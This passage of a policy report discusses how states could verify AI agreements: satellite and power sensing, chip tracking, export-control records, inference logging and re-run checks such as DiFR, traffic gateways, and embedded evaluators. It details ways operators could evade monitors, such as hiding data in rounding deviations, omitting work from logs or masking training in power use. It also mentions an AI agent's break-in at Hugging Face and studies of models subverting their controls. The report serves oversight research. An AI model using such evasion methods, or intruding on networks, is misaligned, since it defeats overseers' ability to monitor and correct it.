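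Thermal images offer a partial remedy, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is operating, but a state can bar a rival's drones from its airspace. Baker and colleagues consider infrared images most useful alongside inspections of suspicious sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that thermal detection of underwater data centers would probably work only in very shallow or calm seas. Satellites could probably spot the construction of an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the finished site would be much harder to find. Ordinary industrial buildings would be an easier disguise, according to the study, because equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff attract no attention.

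### Electricity use

A data centre draws a lot of power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. An analyst with a utility's records could look for this pattern, but a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or a way to steal the data. The pattern can also mislead, because refrigerated warehouses, continuous industrial processes and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

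A site does not show up in electricity consumption records until it switches on. Requests for new grid connections come earlier, and Epoch has used an American grid operator's announcements of large new loads. A military site with its own generators would not appear in either kind of record. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens or low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

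Power use is also becoming a weaker sign as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 2.4 MW in three years, well below the size at which Clymer's program worked.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. One reason is that a state could probably hide a training run by splitting it among clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and the world already had some 500 data centres of more than 10 MW.

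They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data-centre power went to non-AI work, so a search for data centres would cover many irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks. Their third reason is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories needed to make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

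An outside analyst can infer who owns how many chips from sales figures, company accounts, customs data and export licences. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for 200 clusters of 5,000 chips.

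Epoch generally assumes that chips begin operating about three months after they are sold. Sales records therefore give much less warning than a construction site, but they also cover chips in buildings that nobody has found. Smuggling and resale can make the recorded owner wrong. The narrow supply chain is also less help in tracking Chinese chips, such as those at Horinger, because Huawei doesn't have to give foreign governments its production records.

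Tracking new chips doesn't locate chips sold before the tracking began, so some search for hidden sites is still needed. Scher and Thiergart favour doing both. Their full scheme also needs inspections or devices installed by agreement to confirm that chips stay where their owners declared them.

### Rental records as a sensor

A company can rent computing capacity without owning any chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

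On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this gap, effective three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies computing capacity above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a rental.

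Under the rule, commercial records can help reveal who is using a data centre. Suppliers must ask whether its customers are Chinese-owned, directly or through intermediaries, and BIS expects them to keep records of the checks. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs. The rule's threshold is about a thirteenth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable, and a licence application can give warning before the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

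The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and in April it put the overall share at more than a third. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Satellites can show the buildings, but the tenants' names come from business records. DayOne, which operates the two largest sites, earns 69% of its revenue from an unnamed company that has a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes the company is ByteDance.

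This rule is a unilateral export control that aims to deny China computing capacity, and the records go to American companies and officials. A customer who answers honestly may lose access to the chips, and so has a strong incentive to hide behind an intermediary. The same questions might get more truthful answers under an agreement that permitted declared rentals.

The rule may also be hard to enforce, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, faces accusations of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion. According to the newsletter, a week after the rule's release President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage. The rule's legal basis is also in doubt, since WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced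 AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

The rule itself has other gaps. It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest content, and Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading could make this "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". To enforce the exemption's limits, BIS would have to know what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, but expects BIS to clarify this. Megaspeed, an intermediary that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation. Its case suggests that Chinese firms were already getting capacity through apparently innocent companies.

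Host countries may supply some of the missing evidence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shared those records, the United States could compare them with suppliers' reports.

### Publications, intelligence and network traces

Published models can reveal what a company has built and sometimes which chips it used. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The laboratories could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them. American researchers can also download China's open models and test their abilities. This evidence becomes available only after training has finished, and a laboratory can keep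 its most capable model private.

Secret intelligence can detect more. An intercepted order or an informant inside a ministry might reveal which model a military unit uses and for what, perhaps before it goes into service. Nobody outside the agencies can say how often they succeed, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate a detection limit for signals intelligence. Informants can be wrong or lie, and intercepted messages may be planted. A government may also be unable to show its evidence to the rival or to allies without exposing the source.

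AI agents leave traces when they act on other people's networks. A network's owner can record the addresses the traffic came from, the accounts the intruder used and the commands it ran. Investigators may infer from the speed and pattern of the activity that an agent was responsible, and may trace the servers to the company renting them out. But an attacker can route traffic through a third country, and identifying an open model reveals little about who ran it. Even a correct trace may not show intent. The Hugging Face break-in came from a test, so tracing it to an American company would not have proved a deliberate American attack. The traces also appear only once the agent is active, although a defender who notices early probing may still have time to block it.

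### Capacity without purpose

Intelligence and network traces occasionally show how someone is using a model, but the more dependable outside methods mostly measure capacity. Epoch acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much of it each customer rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without customer checks or something similar. Those checks can identify the company using the compute, but a company can run many models for many purposes.

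Evidence about computing capacity is most useful for checking limits on scale. It can show that a country has too few chips for a forbidden deployment, provided the country has not hidden others. It seldom reveals a change in how chips are used. The Horinger site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. A forbidden deployment on 5,000 of them would use about 6% of that capacity, and if those chips had previously been doing permitted work, satellite images would probably look the same.

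## Monitoring inside data centres

Evidence of what chips are doing has to come from inside the data centre, and a rival can normally collect it only with the owner's consent. In most proposals, the inspected party keeps a record of what its chips do, and the monitoring party checks a small random sample of it. Researchers have tested several of the components, mostly on small models or in simulation, and companies are still building pilots of the complete system.

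### From declaration to comparison

Suppose a state agrees that a certain cluster will serve only one approved model, which has passed agreed safety tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by a hardware firm that builds such equipment, gives a similar claim as an example of what states might want to prove. Checking it would take six steps:

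1. The inspected party declares the cluster's chips and gives the monitoring party a hash of the approved model. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but the code doesn't reveal what the file contains.
2. The cluster records every request and answer, along with the model version, the settings and the random numbers it used.
3. The inspected party sends hashes of these records to the monitoring party and keeps the records themselves.
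4. The monitoring party picks some of the hashes at random, and the inspected party has to produce the matching records. If it has altered a record, the hash no longer fits.
5. The two sides re-run the chosen requests on the approved model, in a facility they both trust.
6. They compare the new answers with the recorded ones, and only the result of the comparison leaves the facility.

The operator has to send the hashes before the random choice of which requests to check, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could prepare honest records for those requests alone. In the protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to a record of the computation and then receives the random challenge. The operator also has to store the records for as long as the other side may ask for them, as *A system overview for near term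 low trust AI compute verification* points out.

If an operator secretly ran a forbidden model and recorded its answers as the approved model's, re-running the recorded work on the approved model would produce different answers. The operator could evade this check by leaving the forbidden work out of the records, since the remaining records would all be genuine.

### Keeping the log complete

A monitoring party can catch missing records by watching every cable that leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway between the cluster and the outside world that hashes all traffic passing through it. If the monitoring party picks a hash for which the operator has no legitimate record, the operator has sent out undeclared data.

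The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the format or timing of the traffic. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that the sender could otherwise choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no signal. To generate the random numbers for the overwriting, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them, so neither side controls the result. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. The design therefore needs no processor that both sides trust, which matters because Chinese and American officials may never agree on who should make one.

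The model's answers remain the largest potential leak. Re-running a model gives slightly different answers even when no one is cheating, so the checker has to tolerate small deviations, and a cheat can hide data in those deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits for each token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Fake hardware failures could leak about another kilobit a day.

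The gateway limits the export of results but doesn't stop forbidden work inside the building. A kilobit holds about a sentence of text, which may be enough for a system to report a weakness it has found in a rival's network. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to other checks. They also assume that the operator has no other way to send data out, such as a hidden radio. Nobody has yet tested the complete device, though they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

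### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. AI chips perform huge numbers of such additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. Occasionally the difference changes which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same request 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

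Their own method, Token-DiFR, avoids comparing whole answers. The checker feeds the recorded answer into the approved model and asks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. Models normally choose with some randomness, so the operator must also record the seed, a number from which the checker can reproduce the same random choices. For each possible token *i*, the model calculates a score *ℓᵢ*, and the seed supplies a random number *gᵢ*. With a temperature setting *T* that controls the amount of randomness, the model picks the token with the highest value of

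*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*.

The checker subtracts the recorded token's *z* from the highest *z* in its own calculation. The difference is zero if the tokens match and usually small if they differ only because of rounding. It tends to be larger if the operator used a different model or settings. One token is weak evidence, so the checker averages the differences over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups per model, some honest and some deliberately wrong. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, Token-DiFR almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens, and typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely.

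Detection was worse when honest operators used different equipment. With a mix of chip types, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight rise in the temperature of the 30-billion-parameter model, although other ways of combining the scores restored performance. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring re-runs on the same type of chip and the same software. The experiments also did not test an important kind of cheating, in which the operator trains away a model's safeguards. Such a model might answer ordinary requests almost exactly as the approved one does and differ mainly on forbidden requests, which may be rare.

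A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. But it shows only that the approved model processed a text, not that the model wrote the text. An operator willing to run both models could write the text with a forbidden one, then run it through the approved one and record valid snapshots.

The same kind of comparison can limit theft of a model's weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, ran the comparison on a separate server and estimated that it would make smuggling the weights out through the model's answers more than 200 times slower. This supports Scher and Thiergart's idea of confining a model to one closely monitored data centre.

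### What checking costs

Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the operator. Because the checker already has the whole answer, it can process the tokens in parallel, which is typically three to five times faster than generating them. At that rate, re-running 1% of a cluster's output would take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the compute used to generate all of the output.

Storage could cost more. *IMMACULATE* (2026), another auditing scheme, records about a kilobyte of internal scores per token, which its designers consider negligible. Their auditors pose as ordinary users and demand proof as soon as they receive an answer, so the operator need not keep the scores for long. A treaty monitor might choose which records to check months later, and the operator would have to keep them all until then. Cankaya and colleagues' 200,000-chip cluster produces up to 400 million tokens a second, which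 at a kilobyte each would take up to about 35 petabytes of storage a day. Recording only the tokens, settings and seeds would take far less space.

Removing the rounding differences would make comparison simpler. Engineers can already make software give identical results on fixed hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole-number arithmetic, so a checker can demand an exact match. Its tests showed only that results match when machines run the computation as declared, and it does not offer a finished protocol against operators who misreport what they ran.

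Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the re-run. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to generate the proof for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) claims a method with much lower overhead, less than 1% for the operator and about 0.1% for the checker.

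### How many records to check

If a fraction *f* of the records breaks the rule, a single random check misses the breach with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* checks find at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 0.1% and 3,000 checks, the detection probability is about 95%. As a rule of thumb, 95% detection takes 3/*f* checks:

| Share of records in breach | 100 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
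|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| **0.1%** | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| **0.01%** | 1% | 26% | 95% |

Checking a huge cluster takes no more re-runs than checking a modest one, as long as each has many more records than are sampled. In the Horinger example, where forbidden work took up about 6% of the site's capacity, 50 re-runs would have a 95% chance of finding some of it if the operator had logged all of it.

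The formula assumes that the log is complete, but an operator who diverted chips in this way would be unlikely to log it. The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every breach it samples. If the checker recognises only half of them, *f* is effectively halved, and 3,000 checks give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. Breaches are harder to recognise in short answers, because a breach that takes 300 tokens to detect may go unnoticed in an answer of 50. An operator who uses the wrong model all the time is easier to catch, because the checker can pool evidence from many answers.

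False alarms add up in the same way. If each honest record had a 1% chance of looking wrong, 3,000 checks would produce about 30 false alarms, and each would need a second look.

Random checks are of little use when a few breaches can do great harm. If an operator hides 50 forbidden requests among a billion records, 3,000 checks have a 0.015% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take about 60 million checks. Sampling is therefore much better for checking which model a cluster normally runs than for detecting rare misuse.

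### Three kinds of hardware

The records are only as trustworthy as the equipment that produces them. In their 2025 report, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. Three of these rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The other three rely on hardware:

| | What it observes | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
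|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the AI chip** | The code, model and data that the chip uses | Sees the computation directly | Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture |
| **Attached network taps** | Data passing between chips or servers | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| **Attached analogue sensors** | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Fit existing chips and can be simple | Imprecise, so small workloads can hide in the margin of error |

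A chip with the right security features could sign a certificate stating which model produced an answer. This would rely on secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets parties run an agreed program on data they keep hidden from each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot for confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

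Such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's related technologies in 2024. A state would have far greater resources. Replacing insecure chips would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described this use of AI chips as needing more research and development.

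Attached devices avoid some of these problems because their designers can put security ahead of speed, and both governments can inspect the design. Network taps record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and an analyst looks for traffic that does not fit the declared work. The analyst cannot do this if the traffic is encrypted and the operator withholds the key. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced components to allow taps on every connection between individual chips.

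Analogue sensors that measure power use can reveal undeclared work. The chips in a training run usually work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern that inference does not produce. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre declared as running only inference. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of hidden training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

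Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding the training worked. An operator who greatly varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

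These figures are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) begins to address this with measurements from a real H200 chip, including training hidden within declared serving. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings that the chips already produce. This adds no overhead, but the monitoring party has to trust readings from the inspected party's own equipment. Telling training from inference also isn't enough to verify the example claim, because a forbidden model serving users may draw power much like an approved one.

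### A cheat picks the weakest check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The monitoring party must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared clusters did no other work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A party that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the easiest.

Suppose the four checks would catch a cheat with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%. A cheat would target the weakest check, so the system's detection probability is about 30%, and raising the best check to 99% would add nothing. Adding a second, independent 30% check to the weakest task would raise the system's detection probability to 51%. Progress on re-running inference therefore does little for an agreement that lacks a way to find hidden chips. This rule is approximate, since a cheat might also split a violation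 into small parts and spread them across several tasks.

### How soon this could work

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with considerable redundancy. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but warn that a determined cheat could probably get round the hardware layers until research advances substantially. In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues forecast workable checks within a few years, using deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that the new tools need not expose the secrets of states or companies.

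Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about two parts of the plan. They call jointly trusted computing infrastructure for re-running work "a tall order", and they think inference is difficult to monitor because verifiers would need to know about every running copy. They also expect most verification methods to need years of research. As a cruder alternative, they suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data freely with each other but send very little outside the group, which would leave enough bandwidth to serve text but not to join a large training run. Such a limit would require physical access but not access to the operator's code.

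*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also relies on physical access. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing AI systems. Chip monitoring would start by determining whether chips are being used for training or inference. The treaty would seek tamper-resistant devices for this, but inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because Scher and colleagues think robust checks probably need it. They consider the agreement technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but it mostly avoids the harder question of which model is answering and what people are asking it.

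The two camps overlap, since Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford Martin report, and they disagree mainly about how much to expect soon, less about what is possible. The doubts matter more for an agreement made in 2026 because the equipment is not yet in place. Pilots may narrow the disagreement. Amodo is building a re-computation system that uses network taps and DiFR on one rack of H200 chips. It reports that another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Even a successful test on one rack would not show whether the method works across a rival's data centres.

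### What escapes

Monitoring inside data centres covers only the chips that the inspected party has declared. An operator can keep perfect records at one site and run the forbidden model at an undeclared site that has no taps or sensors. Finding the undeclared site depends on chip tracking, satellites, intelligence services and informants.

Small deployments can escape monitoring even when their chips are legal. Baker and colleagues designed their system only for large-scale use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are much stricter and would prohibit more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. This limit makes sense for training, but 16 chips can do a lot of inference. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip in a large cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 16 chips would produce 32,000 tokens a second, enough for 320 agents using 100 tokens a second each.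 A very large model would support fewer agents. For models whose weights are not public, Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features or network taps could help by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips.

Secret military sites are harder to monitor because a government may refuse to declare them, let alone give a rival their records. The two sides could openly exempt these sites, knowing that the agreement would then not cover some of the most dangerous uses. If they include the sites but nobody can inspect them, the agreement will set limits that monitoring cannot verify.

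Even a perfect log cannot show the purpose of a permitted request. If someone asks the approved model to find flaws in a widely used program, the re-run confirms that the approved model answered, and a test inside the trusted facility may flag the subject as sensitive. But a company planning to fix the flaws and an intelligence agency planning to exploit them could send exactly the same request.

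## Auditors, whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees often know things that a log can't show, such as why someone made a request or whether colleagues skipped a safety test. A government can use this knowledge only if it gets out of the company, and it can't warn a rival about an incident it hasn't heard of. There are five main routes out:

| Route | What it can reveal | Whom it depends on | How it can fail |
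|---|---|---|---|
| **External auditor** | Whether a company's controls exist and work | The company, which usually chooses and pays the auditor | The contract leaves out the part that matters |
| **Embedded evaluator** | Training, internal use and unreleased models | The company, for access and the right to publish | The company withholds records or redacts findings |
| **Interview** | Reasons, doubts and unwritten practices | Staff who are willing to speak candidly | Staff fear dismissal, or the company picks who speaks |
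| **Whistleblower** | Secret projects and concealed breaches | An insider who accepts the risk | Few people know, and none comes forward |
| **Incident report** | A particular harmful event | The company's ability to detect it and willingness to report it | The company misses the event, or the law doesn't cover it |

### Auditors and the White House accord

The broadest American commitment to outside audits is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company should have under the accord: internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor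 or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Officials and the companies added dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day. The technical controls have no published completion date. In the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies promise only "a roadmap and timeline" for them by the end of December.

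The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so six auditors examining six companies could each use a different method. Clean reports on different companies would then be hard to compare.

The accord also does little to inform the government. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the internal team and the auditors report to the board committee. None of the four layers includes a report to a public authority. An auditor who discovered a serious breach could meet every commitment in the accord by telling only the company's directors.

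Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent third-party audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Until then, American audits of these models rest mainly on voluntary promises.

The federal government also reviews advanced models, under a voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June. A White House official told reporters that the framework was finished by its deadline of 1 August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the administration would not comment on whether it would publish the framework. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the arrangement a secret licensing system in practice. Washington may learn a good deal about American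 models from these reviews, but Beijing can't judge how much because it doesn't know what the companies have to hand over.

China has made American self-policing a condition for talks. In a post before the September dialogue, Chinese state broadcaster CCTV argued that the United States should first investigate its own AI companies and open their methods to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress replies that this has mostly happened already, citing the Illinois law and state attorneys general's investigations of OpenAI. That reply is only partly convincing because the Illinois audits have not begun and the federal framework has not been published.

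### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An auditor who arrives shortly before a product's release misses much of what happens earlier. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers used to receive the final version of a model, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and a tester who sees only the model can't examine those procedures. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

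METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a lighter version for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of waiting for a product release, which suits limits on internal deployment. However, METR needed the developers' approval to disclose non-public information.

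Anthropic pledged in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they cover.

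Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker rights. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. The team will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitoring the model's reasoning could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded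 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish findings.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice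 of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without legal compulsion, but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Evaluators' right to describe what they couldn't check partly protects their work. Apollo may publish the conditions and limitations of its assessment, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If a report lists the records the company withheld, a government learns which ones to request, though it still needs the power to demand them.

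Access is also of limited use without time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site and eventually had six. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. A permanent team could start with more knowledge of the company's systems, but it would face the same volume of records.

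Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, which seems to rule out Accenture. Nonprofits that use their own funds avoid this conflict, but they still need the company's goodwill to get access.

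No AI evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has a position like that of the inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. They work for the government, so the operator doesn't choose them and they report what they learn directly to the regulator.

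### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews can uncover things an evaluator wouldn't think to look for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She criticised OpenAI's programme because only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on Apollo's approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

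Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an employee's accurate account out of a report if no document supports it.

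Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for interviews, since it gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff. For AI, he suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. This would reassure the host government, though researchers might be less willing to admit to a breach by their government with one of its officials in the room. Scher also proposes regular written statements in which at least five employees from different divisions confirm that no forbidden work is under way. These statements reveal nothing by themselves, but several people would have to lie to produce a false one.

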